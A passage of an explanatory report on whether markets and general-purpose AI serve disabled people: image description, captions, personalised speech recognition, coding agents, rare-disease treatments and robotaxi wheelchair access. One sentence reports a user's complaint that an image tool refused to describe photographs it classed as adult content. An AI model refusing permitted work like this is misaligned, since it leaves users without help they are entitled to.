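A rival explanation is that disabled people are a large and profitable market that companies misjudge. About 24 percent of people in the UK and 27 percent in the United States have a disability by official definitions. Managers who know few disabled people may underestimate how much disabled people would buy, or assume that they want only medical equipment. If so, the remedy is better information, and the first companies to notice this demand should profit.

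The headcounts only weakly support this view. The British figure of 16 million includes people with difficulties in mobility, mental health, behaviour and much else, and no single product serves them all. The counts also depend on the source. India's 2011 census found that 2.2 percent of people were disabled, while a survey from 2019 to 2021 found about 4.5 percent.

Apple's earbuds are better evidence that the hearing-aid industry may have overlooked customers who wanted something cheap and inconspicuous, since hearing features in ordinary earbuds have reached more people than over-the-counter (OTC) hearing aids have. But nobody outside Apple knows how many people bought AirPods for the hearing feature, and Apple would have made the earbuds without it. Supporters of the new law on OTC aids, by contrast, expected more buyers than came.

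Companies that built specialised devices have often struggled. Second Sight, an American company, sold an implant that gave some blind people a limited form of artificial vision. About 350 people worldwide received one. The company stopped making it in 2019 and nearly closed the following year, and in 2022 the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* reported that users could no longer count on repairs or replacement parts. Such cases suggest that companies are more likely to have missed customers whom an existing product could serve with modest changes than customers who need a specialised device. The evidence is limited, because there are only a handful of cases and some of these companies may have had poor products or managers.

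Failures like Second Sight's also make the next specialised device harder to sell. People considering an implant and insurers deciding whether to pay for it both have to ask whether the manufacturer will still exist in ten years.

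## How far general-purpose AI serves small groups of users

Apple could add a hearing feature to its earbuds cheaply because music listeners had already paid for the earbuds' design. General-purpose AI, a model that a company trains once at great cost and uses for many tasks, may extend that advantage to almost any software product. Programmers and office workers pay for the training, so a company that wants to serve a small group pays only to adapt the model. If adapting it is cheap enough, the company can serve that group profitably despite its size.

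Suppose, for example, that a developer can now build Product B, the speech aid for 50,000 people who can each pay $400, on an existing model for $15 million instead of $60 million.

| Cost of developing B | Profit on $20m of revenue | Users needed to break even at $400 each |
|---|---|---|
| $60m | −$40m | 150,000 |
| $15m | $5m | 37,500 |
| $1m | $19m | 2,500 |
| $20,000 | $19.98m | 50 |

At $15 million the developer makes a profit without a subsidy. B is worth building even if its value is measured only by what users can pay, so the decision to build it doesn't require settling the dispute about welfare weights.

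The example assumes that serving one more user costs nothing, though. The $5 million profit disappears if computing and support cost more than $100 per user, or if a rival builds a similar aid and takes half the buyers, leaving each company with $10 million of revenue and $15 million of costs. A group of 5,000 people with the same budgets would bring in only $2 million. How much general-purpose AI helps therefore depends on how far the cost of adapting it falls and which other costs remain.

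### Image description and captions

Software that describes images for blind people fits the optimistic argument well, because a model that can read a chart for an office worker can also read a letter for someone who can't see it. The most detailed evidence on use comes from *The AI Quagmire*, a report by Silverman, Whistler and colleagues (2026) for the American Foundation for the Blind. They surveyed 1,735 American adults between July and October 2025, of whom 1,070 had a disability or health condition. All respondents already used AI, and 72 percent had at least a bachelor's degree, so the survey provides little evidence about people these tools haven't reached.

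Forty-four percent of the disabled participants had used AI to describe images, compared with 26 percent of the others. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, looked more closely at the same survey. Among blind and low-vision participants, 79 percent used the descriptions. About half of those users did so every day, while only 9 percent of sighted users needed a description daily. Nearly all the blind and low-vision users had the tools read text, and three-quarters used them to identify things such as the contents of a can.

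About two-thirds of all users rated the descriptions as mostly or extremely accurate. But 21 percent of blind and low-vision users said a mistake had harmed them, compared with 9 percent of sighted users. One person asked for the directions on a tube of skin medication and got the answer "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day." That mistake was obvious, but a wrong dose for the right medicine would be much harder to catch.

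Disabled users rated image descriptions as more accurate than other users did, but captions as less accurate. Silverman and colleagues suggest that disabled users can detect errors in captions more easily. High ratings from people who can't see the picture are therefore weak evidence that the descriptions are right, and may also reflect how much better a flawed description is than none.

The complaints were often about needs that sighted customers don't have, such as blind users' need to be told where to point the camera. For reading sensitive documents, 60 percent of users preferred AI to a human reader if the tool didn't save or share the images, but only 17 percent of disabled users did if it shared them with a technology company.

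Captions have an even broader market. Of the survey's 842 users of automatic captions, only 54 were deaf or hard of hearing, and the rest mostly used captions for videos and meetings. Mass demand has made captions common, but not good enough for the people who depend on them. Sixty-four percent of users thought human captions were better, and 14 percent preferred automatic ones. Thirteen of the 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing users said an error had harmed them. One caption user saw the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony. Another participant complained that captions are very poor at transcribing the speech of communication aids, so a tool that helps one group can fail when used with a tool that another group needs.

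Automatic captions are a clear gain where nobody would have hired a captioner. However, Hanuschock and Silverman report that automation increasingly replaces human captioners, and the meeting organiser often makes the choice rather than the deaf person attending. In those cases the organiser saves money and the user gets a worse service. The survey doesn't measure how often this happens.

### Teaching a model one person's speech

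Speech recognition is a harder test, because general models can fail almost completely for people with dysarthria, a condition that makes it difficult to control the muscles used for speech. Researchers measure failure by the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

Added words count as errors, so the rate can exceed 100 percent.

A few hours of recordings can help because the model has to learn only how one person's speech differs from the speech it was trained on. OpenAI's Whisper, a speech recogniser that anyone can download, has already learned from millions of hours of audio how sounds form words and which words tend to follow one another. In fine-tuning, a computer runs each recording through the model, compares the result with the correct transcript, and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine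 its output, to make the correct transcript more likely. The computer repeats this for the whole set several times.

With few recordings and more than a billion weights, a model can memorise the recordings instead of learning the voice. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces that risk by leaving the original weights W alone and learning a small correction, the product of two narrow grids of numbers:

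new weights = W + B × A

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. If B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, together they contain 16,000. Training so few numbers also takes much less memory, so a good desktop computer is enough.

Paulo Condado, a Portuguese researcher with cerebral palsy and dysarthria, used this method to build a recogniser for himself. He recorded 765 samples of his speech, totalling 3 hours and 22 minutes. His colleague Fernando Lobo, who hadn't seen those sentences, wrote 100 new ones for the test. The word error rate fell from 30 to 12 percent, as Condado and Lobo (2026) report in *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*. Condado then wrote a phone app that repeats what he says in a synthetic voice after about two seconds, and he uses it for tasks such as ordering coffee. The test took place in a quiet office,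 and the recogniser works noticeably worse in noisy places.

In *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech*, Huber, Kernahan and Waibel (2026) measured how the results depend on the amount of data. Their only speaker, a German with a serious brain disease, read fairy tales aloud at home and later used the speech recogniser in daily life, correcting its mistakes.

| Recordings used for training | Word errors, fairy tales | Word errors, corrected everyday speech |
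|---|---|---|
| None | 128.4% | 109.7% |
| 1.4 hours | 15.8% | 38.0% |
| 22.5 hours | 10.7% | 16.1% |
| 90 hours or more | 9.7% | 7.8% |

The first 1.4 hours brought most of the improvement, but still left more than a third of the words wrong in the everyday recordings. Getting that figure below 10 percent took about 90 hours of reading, which the speaker found a great effort and did with long breaks. The user was doing part of the development work, which doesn't appear in any company's accounts. LoRA also made 15 to 39 percent more errors here than adjusting all the weights, possibly because the speech was so unlike the model's training data.

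These are single speakers who were determined to make the method work, so the average result may be worse. Raja, Ganesan and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition*, tried training a model on speech from other people with dysarthria before adapting it to the individual. Their best approach cut the average word error rate from 71 to 32 percent, still nearly one error for every three words.

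Synthetic speech can replace some of the recording. *Improved Dysarthric Speech to Text Conversion via TTS Personalization* (2025) used a speaker's recordings from before the illness to generate artificial impaired speech. Training the speech-to-text system on both real and artificial speech reduced the word error rate from at least 65 percent to 18.3 percent.

Another approach is to pool recordings from many people, so that each new user needs to record little or nothing. When the University of Illinois began doing this, the largest database of atypical speech included 16 people with cerebral palsy, according to the Speech Accessibility Project (2025). About 2,000 people had contributed by September 2025, and Microsoft's general recogniser became 18 to 60 percent more accurate with the new data, depending on the speaker's disability. A competition using the recordings cut the word error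 rate from 18 to 8 percent, the Speech Accessibility Project (2026) reports. Zoom has since measured an error rate of 5.72 percent for its ordinary recogniser on the project's recordings, while seven rival systems scored between 12 and 22 percent.

People with milder speech impairments may soon need no special product. General models can barely recognise the speech of the most severely affected people, who will probably still need to provide individual recordings. Pooling recordings from many speakers has fixed costs, including finding speakers and complying with the law. The Speech Accessibility Project says it can't recruit in Illinois, Texas or Washington because of state privacy laws.

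The case also shows that a company won't necessarily adapt a system just because doing so is cheap. Condado had wanted such a recogniser for almost 21 years and finally had to build it himself, using a desktop computer, free software and a few hours of recordings.

### Communication aids and homemade software

People who can't speak often use an app or device that turns typed words or selected pictures into speech. Makers of these aids can reuse expensive parts of mass products. Proloquo, which had 300,000 users in 2023, added the voices built into Apple's phones and tablets (Apple, 2023). But voices made for mass products don't suit everyone. Of the 27 users of communication aids in the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, seven rated their voice as bad or very bad, and six said it didn't represent them at all.

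Writing a basic app has become quick. Three speech therapists and six student programmers built a working prototype of a communication aid in one week. The app was still in testing when two of them described the project in Closing The Gap (2026), a magazine about assistive technology. The therapists expect that it will be slower to fit the vocabulary to each person and change it as that person's language develops. In the same issue, two employees of Lingraphica, which makes communication aids, write that people often underuse their devices because families and teachers get too little training. Lingraphica offers coaching with its devices, so it has an interest in promoting training, but the claim fits the experience with hearing aids.

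Coding agents, which write and test software from a plain description, let some users make their own software instead of relying on a company to make it. Aaron Preece, a blind editor with essentially no coding experience, describes trying this in the American Foundation for the Blind's *DIY Accessibility*. He used a subscription costing about $20 a month to make a patch that lets his screen reader, which reads the display aloud, work with a computer game. The patch took more than ten rounds of testing and correction. He points out that for niche software with few blind users, such a patch might "never have been commercially viable."

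Relatives can also build such software. Silicon Florist's *Vibes DIY chats with sibling with zero coding experience who enhanced communication* (2025) describes a man who made communication software for his brother, who can communicate only by moving his head. Scientific American's *How one mom built an AI tutor for her dyslexic son* covers a similar project by a mother who can't code. Journalists rarely write about relatives who gave up, so these stories don't show how often such projects succeed.

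*Bespoke Visual Assistance* (Seehorn, Jammoa and colleagues, 2026) followed five blind and low-vision people who used a coding agent for two months and made 37 camera tools. The successful ones included a tool for finding an Uber and another for describing people's hand gestures. One participant's first five tools fell short, but he did better once he wrote shorter, more careful instructions and expected to revise them. Other tools failed because the underlying model couldn't do the task. A tool for reading Braille, for instance, produced text that wasn't on the page. All five participants had technical experience and are co-authors of the study, so most users would probably find making such tools harder.

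A tool that someone makes for themselves with a coding agent needs only one user. It takes the maker's time but doesn't have to earn revenue, and the maker may be able to share it at almost no cost. But the same agents also help everyone else make software faster, and much of that software shuts disabled people out. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (2026) tested 90 websites built by coding agents and found accessibility violations in every one.

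### Costs that do not shrink with the software

Making a tool reliable enough is expensive when a mistake could hurt someone. Suppose a tool reads medicine labels correctly 99 times out of 100. A blind person who checks three labels a day will get about 11 wrong answers a year. If they have to ask a sighted person to confirm every reading, the tool saves them little effort.

Proving that a tool rarely makes mistakes takes a lot of testing. To be 95 percent confident that it makes fewer than one mistake in 10,000 readings, a tester needs about 30,000 readings in a row without a mistake. A small group has few users to share the cost of this testing. A regulator may also require evidence before a company can sell software for a medical purpose, and the company may have to repeat some of the tests when its supplier replaces the underlying model.

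Equipment also remains a cost. Condado's app sends his speech to a desktop computer with 64 gigabytes of memory because affordable phones can't yet run the model well. A better model also doesn't do physical work, such as shaping the socket of an artificial leg or lifting someone out of a bath.

Product B could afford at most $100 per user for everything beyond development, and two hours with a trainer at $50 an hour would use all of it. General-purpose AI can answer some of the questions a trainer would, but a person who can't yet operate the aid may not be able to ask them.

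### Rare diseases

AI has made it much cheaper to search for new uses of existing drugs. In February 2025, a team led by University of Pennsylvania researchers reported on a patient with a severe form of Castleman disease, a rare immune disorder. Their software had compared about 4,000 existing drugs and ranked adalimumab, a common arthritis drug, as the most promising. The patient had been about to enter hospice care and was in remission almost two years later.

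One patient's recovery can't show how well a drug works in general, and trials are still expensive. In Yin's model of orphan drugs, if all the work before trials were free, developers would save only as much as they did under the old 50 percent tax credit, and most rare diseases would still have too few patients for a company to develop a drug.

The saving may be larger for an existing drug, because doctors already know a good deal about its safety. But once cheap generics are on sale, companies have little reason to pay for a trial of the drug in a rare disease. Even if the FDA grants seven years of exclusivity for that use, doctors can often prescribe a generic that another company sells for a common disease. AI can therefore find many promising matches between existing drugs and rare diseases that no company wants to test.

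Treatments for a single patient have also become possible. In May 2025, doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby, KJ Muldoon, with gene editing designed for his own mutation. He had a rare disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. The team designed, tested and made the treatment in six months, and afterwards he could eat more protein and needed less medicine. Advances in gene editing mattered much more than AI, but the economics resemble those of fine-tuning because researchers can reuse much of the treatment for another patient and change the short piece of genetic material that guides the editor to the mutation.

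Designing a treatment for one child therefore costs far less than it did, but making it safely and caring for the child in hospital are still expensive. One of KJ's doctors put the cost close to that of a liver transplant, which is more than $800,000, and suppliers had contributed some of the work. Regulatory approval may become cheaper, because in February 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on approving such treatments with evidence from very few patients, provided that the genetic cause is known and the treatment is shown to correct it. Even so, a company can't recover its costs from a single patient unless an insurer accepts a very high price.

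### Depending on products made for others

A small group that relies on a mass product has little influence over it. One blind participant told Silverman and colleagues that an update had changed how a screen reader and voice assistant worked, which was "extremely stressful and involved an emergency." A sighted user might have found the same update a minor nuisance.

Companies also withdraw products. In 2023 Microsoft closed Soundscape, an app that used three-dimensional sound to help blind people find their way on foot. One of Condado's earlier programs spoke his typed messages during phone calls through Skype, which Microsoft shut down in 2025. The program was about 18 years old by then, so few people may still have been using it, but the case shows how a decision about a mass product can disable an aid that depends on it.

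Prices can change too. In 2023 the discussion site Reddit announced that it would charge outside apps for using its data, including some that blind people relied on because they worked better with screen readers. After protests, Reddit exempted non-commercial accessibility apps. Those users kept their access because they complained publicly and the exemption cost Reddit little, and neither will always be true.

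Some problems come from settings that suit most people. A participant with a physical disability complained to the American Foundation for the Blind that an image tool refused to describe photographs it classed as adult content. In Seehorn and colleagues' study, one person wanted a tool to describe where food was on a plate by clock position. The tool's standing instructions allowed only the upper half of the clock because they were written for navigation, where the lower half would be behind the user.

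Special-purpose products also disappear. The makers of the Second Sight implant and the iBOT wheelchair both stopped selling them, and a company with only a few hundred customers can easily fail. A large company is more likely to survive, but it may still drop a feature that few customers use. What happens after a product is discontinued may matter more than who made it. Microsoft published Soundscape's code, so other developers could keep a version running, whereas Second Sight's users had trouble getting parts for their implants.

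Models that people can download and run themselves offer more protection. OpenAI can't withdraw the copy of Whisper on Condado's computer or start charging him for it, and it won't change unless he installs an update. But he has to keep the whole system working himself, and a user without his skills would need someone else to do it.

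## Self-driving vehicles for older, blind and disabled people

In 2012 Google invited Steve Mahan, a blind man who had run a centre for blind people in California, to be the first outside passenger in its self-driving car, with a safety driver on board. In 2015 Mahan became the first passenger to travel on public roads in a fully autonomous car with no safety driver, as Kagan-Kans (2026) recounts in *Robotaxis could be revolutionary for blind people*. Google's project later became Waymo, which now sells rides in self-driving taxis, or robotaxis.

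Mahan's rides suggested that people who can't drive would benefit from a car built for everyone, much as blind people benefit from image software built for office workers. But each car trip costs money, and the passenger has to be able to reach the car and get in.

### How many people cannot drive, and what they lose

About 235 million Americans have a driving licence and roughly 100 million don't. Most of those without one are children, and only about 35 million are old enough to drive. That figure is a poor measure of need, because some of these people live in Manhattan and don't need a car, while many older people keep a licence long after they stop driving. In a 2017 federal travel survey, about 25 million Americans reported a disability that made it hard to travel outside the home. Worldwide, about 289 million people are blind or have low vision, according to *Designing for Dignity while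 Driving* (2025), though most of them live far from any robotaxi service.

Daniel Foley and colleagues estimated in 2002 that American men who were driving in their early seventies would live about seven years after they stopped, and women about ten. In a 2016 review of 16 studies, Stanford Chihuri and colleagues found that older people who had stopped driving had nearly twice the odds of depressive symptoms. But people often stop because of a stroke, failing eyesight or early dementia, any of which can cause depression directly, so a ride service would probably reduce depression less than that figure suggests.

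A modest benefit can justify the cost of subsidising rides. Suppose a public body pays $20 toward each of 100 rides a year for someone who has stopped driving. If it values a QALY at $100,000, the $2,000 is well spent as long as the rides add at least 0.02 QALYs a year, or about a week in full health. This doesn't count the time saved for the daughter or neighbour who would otherwise do the driving.

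### Pilots in retirement communities and small towns

Some of the first self-driving companies chose older people as customers. Retirement communities have slow, quiet roads and many residents who have given up driving or soon will, and a company can often get permission to operate from a single owner. The start-up Voyage began in 2017 at a community of about 4,000 people in San Jose, then expanded to The Villages in Florida, which had about 125,000. Another company, Optimus Ride, ran shuttles at a retirement community in Fairfield, California, and at an industrial park in Brooklyn.

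Both companies kept staff in their vehicles, and neither lasted. Cruise, the robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, bought Voyage in 2021 and concentrated on San Francisco. The car-parts maker Magna took over Optimus Ride's technology and much of its staff in 2022.

The self-driving industry saw older people as attractive customers while its technology was weak, because the roads where they lived were easy to drive. They became less attractive once the cars could handle busier streets with more passengers. Waymo likewise opened its first public service in the suburbs of Phoenix before it moved into central San Francisco.

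Public money took self-driving vehicles to places that companies would not have chosen. In 2022 May Mobility, a Michigan company, began a free service called goMARTI in Grand Rapids, Minnesota, a rural town of about 11,000 people. Three of its five minivans could carry a wheelchair, and an attendant rode in each minivan. The funders included local foundations and the state, and more public money extended the service beyond the planned 18 months.

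May Mobility's cars also joined the public minibus service in Arlington, Texas, in 2021. One of the five vehicles was wheelchair-accessible. A federal grant of $1.7 million supported the project, which carried about 28,000 passengers in its first year, many of them students. If the grant covered only that year, it came to about $60 per passenger.

In December 2023, May Mobility ran its first service without an attendant in Sun City, Arizona, another retirement community. It has since agreed to offer rides through Uber and Lyft. According to the trade site EVwire, May Mobility's wheelchair-accessible rides still need an attendant.

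Japan has tried a much simpler vehicle. Since 2023, driverless carts in the rural town of Eiheiji have followed a cable buried under a two-kilometre path, at no more than 12 kilometres an hour. The carts suit a short fixed route but can't take someone to a hospital in the next town.

Passenger numbers don't show whether these services improved people's lives. A resident who takes a free shuttle may be making a trip that was impossible before, or replacing a lift from a friend. A better test would be to offer the service in some neighbourhoods before others and compare how often people in the two groups leave home.

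Cruise came closest to a commercial robotaxi for wheelchair users. In 2023 it introduced a wheelchair-accessible version of the Origin, its shuttle with no steering wheel, and planned to put it into service in 2024. That October, one of Cruise's ordinary cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California suspended Cruise's permits. In July 2024 General Motors halted the Origin indefinitely and switched Cruise to the next version of the Chevrolet Bolt, an ordinary car. It cited uncertainty over the rules for vehicles with no steering wheel and the Bolt's lower cost per vehicle. That December it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. Neither reason for halting the Origin concerned demand from wheelchair users, so the decision is not evidence that too few of them wanted it. The accessible version depended on the Origin, so wheelchair users lost it when General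 Motors switched to the cheaper car.

### Why robotaxis went to big cities

A robotaxi has costs that the operator pays every day however many passengers it carries, including the vehicle itself, the depot, cleaning and remote staff. If D is that daily cost, n the number of rides a day, k the running cost per mile, and m and e the miles per ride with and without a passenger, then

cost per ride = D ÷ n + k × (m + e)

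The figures below are invented. They assume a daily cost of $150 and a running cost of 50 cents a mile.

| | City centre | Small town |
|---|---|---|
| Rides per vehicle per day | 25 | 6 |
| Daily cost per ride | $6 | $25 |
| Miles per ride, with passenger and empty | 4 and 2 | 6 and 6 |
| Running cost per ride | $3 | $6 |
| Total cost per ride | $9 | $31 |

With a human driver working ten hours at $25 an hour, in an ordinary car that costs $50 a day, a ride in the small town would cost $56. Automation therefore saves more per ride in the town than in the city, where the same driver and car would cost $15 a ride. But an automated ride in the town still costs $31, which is more than many older people can pay for a trip to the shops. With an attendant on board, as in most of the pilots, it costs about $73, because the operator pays for both the technology and a person.

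Sending the vehicle to the city may be the right choice. Moving it to the town would replace 25 rides a day with 6, so each ride there would have to do more than four times as much good to justify the move. It may well do so if the city passengers would otherwise have taken an ordinary taxi and the people in the town would have stayed at home. But that extra benefit doesn't show up in a company's accounts unless somebody pays for it.

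Using an existing car also saves money, because the manufacturer's ordinary customers share the cost of designing and crash-testing it. Uber plans a fleet of at least 20,000 robotaxis based on the Gravity, an electric SUV that Lucid already sells. It intends to start in the San Francisco Bay Area and reach Houston by mid-2027, as Gil (2026) reports in *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi*.

Robotaxi service is growing quickly where many people already pay for rides. By June 2026 Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 10 American cities, and it had raised $16 billion in February, according to *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026). In one week in October, it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Tesla has small driverless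 fleets in four cities in Texas and Florida. Uber began offering rides in London in September in 15 automated cars, each with a safety driver.

Politics also affects where self-driving cars operate. Popa attributes Waymo's absence from New York City, the country's most lucrative market for such rides, to opposition from politicians, unions and the taxi lobby. Rural areas have mostly lacked service because few companies have tried to provide it. Several people in the American Foundation for the Blind's survey had ridden in a self-driving car while travelling but couldn't get one at home. Others pointed out that companies concentrate on large cities, which often have good public transport already.

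### Blind riders and the standard car

Blind passengers can gain a great deal from robotaxis and need few changes to the standard vehicle. Heydarian, Whistler and Silverman (2026), in *Navigating Toward AI*, analysed the transport questions from the survey that also asked about image descriptions and captions. Forty-seven percent of blind and low-vision participants thought it "extremely important" for companies to develop autonomous vehicles, compared with 12 percent of sighted people. No other disability group differed so clearly from people without disabilities.

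The most likely reason is that 83 percent of the blind and low-vision participants didn't drive. Age also mattered, even after accounting for whether participants drove. Among participants over 65, 57 percent thought developing the vehicles was at least somewhat important, compared with 40 percent of those aged 18 to 25.

Part of the appeal of self-driving cars for blind people is avoiding human drivers. American law gives blind people the right to take a guide dog in a taxi or a ride-hailing car, such as an Uber or Lyft, but drivers often refuse. In an online survey from 2023 and 2024 that Kagan-Kans cites, 73 percent of ride-hailing users with guide dogs reported dropped trips, as did nearly half of those with canes or sighted guides. Claire Stanley of the American Council of the Blind described a driver who drove past her without stopping, after which the app began looking for another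 car. A robotaxi has no driver to refuse a guide dog, though the company's rules would still have to allow one.

Current service still has faults. Only 17 of 35 blind and low-vision riders (49 percent) said the experience was fully accessible to them, compared with 75 percent of sighted riders. With so few respondents, the true share of blind and low-vision riders could easily be as low as a third or as high as nearly two-thirds. Their main problems were finding the car, a lack of audio cues, and getting out in a safe place near their destination. One said the car had dropped them far from where they were going "more times than I can count", and that complaining changed nothing.

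Software can fix most of these problems, for example with a sound that guides the passenger to the door or better walking directions after the drop-off. A company can write that software once and use it in every car. This costs little compared with making the cars drive safely, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain the remaining faults. Blind passengers are a small share of customers, and a company may address their complaints after those that affect more people.

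Price also limits the benefit. Only 36 percent of disabled riders said they could afford an autonomous vehicle whenever they wanted or needed one, and 22 percent said they couldn't afford one again. Most participants had degrees and recent jobs, so disabled people in general are probably worse off than they were. Participants also didn't see the cars as a replacement for buses and trains. Ninety-eight percent rated good public transport as at least somewhat important, while 47 percent said the same of developing autonomous vehicles.

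Some older people also need help that a car alone can't give. In *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'* (Giles, 2026), Rensa Gaunt of the campaign group Inclusion London points out that many disabled passengers rely on the driver to help them find the taxi, carry luggage or use a ramp. Gaunt is also excited that a driverless taxi couldn't refuse a guide dog. The same vehicle may therefore give a fit person with poor sight more independence without helping a frail person who can't board alone.

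### Why a wheelchair needs a different vehicle

Some wheelchair users can fold their chair, lift it into an ordinary car and move to a seat. Many others, especially people with heavy powered chairs, need a ramp or lift, enough headroom to stay in the chair, and a way to secure it. No company sells or runs a robotaxi designed from the start to take a passenger in a wheelchair, although May Mobility has automated minivans with ramps.

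Of the 159 participants with physical disabilities in the survey of riders, 68 didn't drive and so might have had much to gain, but only 9 had ever been in an autonomous vehicle. Because so few had ridden, Heydarian and colleagues left them out of the questions about what the ride was like. A company that relies on passenger surveys to choose improvements will miss people who can't get into its vehicles.

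Floor height is the first engineering problem. Converters of ordinary minivans usually lower the floor to make room for the passenger and keep the ramp from being too steep. Electric cars carry a thick battery in the floor, which gets in the way of ramps, as Fitzgerald (2026) explains in *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims*.

Even a good ramp is steeper if the car stops away from the kerb. If the car's floor is 16 inches above the road, a 60-inch ramp slopes at about 15 degrees when it comes down on the road and about 10 degrees when it comes down on a 6-inch kerb. A powered-wheelchair user who tried an automated vehicle with a ramp told Heydarian and colleagues that a ramp to street level would be very steep and unsafe. A robotaxi therefore has to find a clear stretch of kerb, which is harder than stopping wherever there is space.

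Someone must also secure the wheelchair. In most accessible taxis, the driver hooks straps to its frame and fastens a separate belt around the passenger. Without a driver, either the passenger or a machine has to do this. London's buses avoid the problem by having wheelchair users ride facing backwards against a padded board, without straps. But a bus is heavy, so its passengers feel much less force in a collision than people in a car. Engineers have built prototypes of automatic restraints for smaller vehicles, some with support from the US transport department's Inclusive Design Challenge. A finished system would have to grip many kinds of wheelchair and release them in an emergency.

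The largest companies have promised to work on wheelchair access but have not said when they will finish. In July 2026 a Tesla policy adviser told Washington's city council that the company was developing a purpose-built, wheelchair-accessible autonomous vehicle in Texas. She gave no date or specifications, according to Electrek's *Tesla says it’s building a wheelchair-accessible robotaxi in Texas*. The obvious candidate is the Robovan, a bus-sized vehicle that Tesla showed in October 2024 but has not priced or scheduled for release. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab has braille on its controls. It also has a seat at wheelchair height, which helps people who can move out of their wheelchair but not those who have to stay in it.

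Waymo told the council that it doesn't manufacture vehicles and hasn't found a fully wheelchair-accessible electric vehicle that suits its equipment. The Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth has said that the company has wheelchair-accessible vehicles, but none with automatic restraints. In San Francisco, at least, human drivers operate these vehicles, according to *2.3 Accessible Emerging Private Passenger Services*, a page from the city's transport agency, SFMTA.

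Waymo's explanation is only partly convincing. It would have more vehicles to choose from if it considered hybrids, since May Mobility has automated hybrid minivans with ramps. Waymo has some reason to prefer electric cars, because a California law will require new autonomous cars to be zero-emission from the 2031 model year. But the Chinese carmaker Zeekr developed a roomy electric van, the Ojai, for Waymo's service, and it is not wheelchair-accessible. *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (Washenko, 2026) reports that Waymo opened the van to all its riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August 2026. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, also designed its own vehicle, which is not wheelchair-accessible either.

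### What ride-hailing did to accessible taxis

Wheelchair users have another reason to worry, because ride-hailing, the last new kind of taxi service, may have left them worse off. Uber and Lyft drivers mostly use their own cars, and few people buy a car with a ramp to drive part-time. HuffPost reported that the number of wheelchair-accessible cabs in San Francisco fell from 100 in 2013 to 64 in 2015. An advisory committee in the District of Columbia attributed the decline there to competition from ride-hailing.

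When passengers who can use any car switch to a cheaper app, taxi companies lose the revenue that helped pay for accessible vehicles, which cost more to buy and maintain. Wheelchair users can't switch to the app, so they lose a service and get no replacement.

SFMTA's *TNCs and Disabled Access* (2019) says ride-hailing gave people with visual disabilities in San Francisco "an unprecedented level of access" to rides on demand, while wheelchair users lost services they had relied on. Disabled people reported taking twice as many taxi trips as ride-hailing trips, while the city as a whole had about 12 ride-hailing trips for every taxi trip.

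Ride-hailing companies have since added some accessible vehicles. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority found that half of California's requests for wheelchair-accessible ride-hailing trips in 2020 went unfilled. In San Francisco in the third quarter of 2022, Uber completed 1,559 of 2,344 such requests and Lyft completed 270 of 295. These figures exclude people who had stopped requesting trips.

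*'I call it the yeti'*, a television investigation by Oberg, reports that ride-hailing cars make up 95 percent of for-hire trips in Washington. But taxis provide about 96 percent of the wheelchair-accessible trips, the city's taxi regulator told NOTUS (*D.C.'s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?*). The regulator counted more than 166,000 wheelchair-accessible taxi rides in 2025, while Oberg reported 23,000 for an earlier year, so the two figures probably don't count the same thing. Neither includes requests that went unfilled. Kelly Mack, who uses a wheelchair, recorded 72 attempts to get a taxi over three years, and 71 percent failed.

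Paying drivers to fill the gap can be expensive. One Washington pilot spent $255,000 on 435 trips, or $586 each. The regulator, DFHV (2026), reports that drivers in a later pilot completed 341 trips by April and received $5,433 in incentives up to March, or about $16 a trip. That figure covers only the bonuses, so the full cost per trip was higher.

New York shows that the decline isn't inevitable. New Yorkers requested 62,500 accessible rides each month, 55,000 of them from ride-hailing and other for-hire cars, according to Gothamist. The city has more than 12,000 wheelchair-accessible taxis and ride-hailing vehicles, and it requires new ride-hailing drivers to use accessible ones. But New York is also much denser than most places, which gives each vehicle more potential passengers, so a smaller city that copied the rule might not get the same result.

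### The disputes in Washington and Nevada

Washington, D.C., allows companies to test autonomous vehicles only with an operator on board. A bill before the city council would have let them carry passengers without one, but limited each fleet to 200 vehicles and banned paid rides until 2028. Companies would have paid $1 million to apply, $5 million for a permit and 15 cents a mile in tax (Fischer and Reinstein, 2026, *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns*). The two initial fees come to $30,000 per vehicle for a full fleet and $120,000 per vehicle for a fleet of 50.

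The bill required companies to let disabled people request and receive rides through the app, but it didn't require vehicles to carry wheelchairs. At a hearing on 13 July 2026, several blind people supported it. One of them, Olivia Norman, said about half the Uber and Lyft drivers she calls refuse her guide dog. Wheelchair users objected that the council was about to repeat its mistake with Uber and Lyft, which it had allowed to operate more than ten years earlier without requiring them to provide accessible rides.

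Jonathan Rogers, who heads the city's taxi regulator, agreed that the earlier law had a "big flaw" and wanted the council to require access this time. He answered Waymo's point about not making its own cars by noting that Washington's small taxi companies don't make theirs either, and usually don't own them, yet the city requires them to make a fifth of their fleets accessible. Oberg found no sign, though, that the city had ever enforced that rule.

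A council committee rejected the bill on 12 November, as Bash (2026) reports in *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*. Jobs and public safety were prominent in the debate, according to Collins (2026) in *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*. Unions and ride-hailing drivers had opposed the bill at the hearing, where witnesses said the city has about 35,000 gig workers. Disabled people's disagreement may have made the bill harder to pass, but it probably wasn't the main reason the bill failed.

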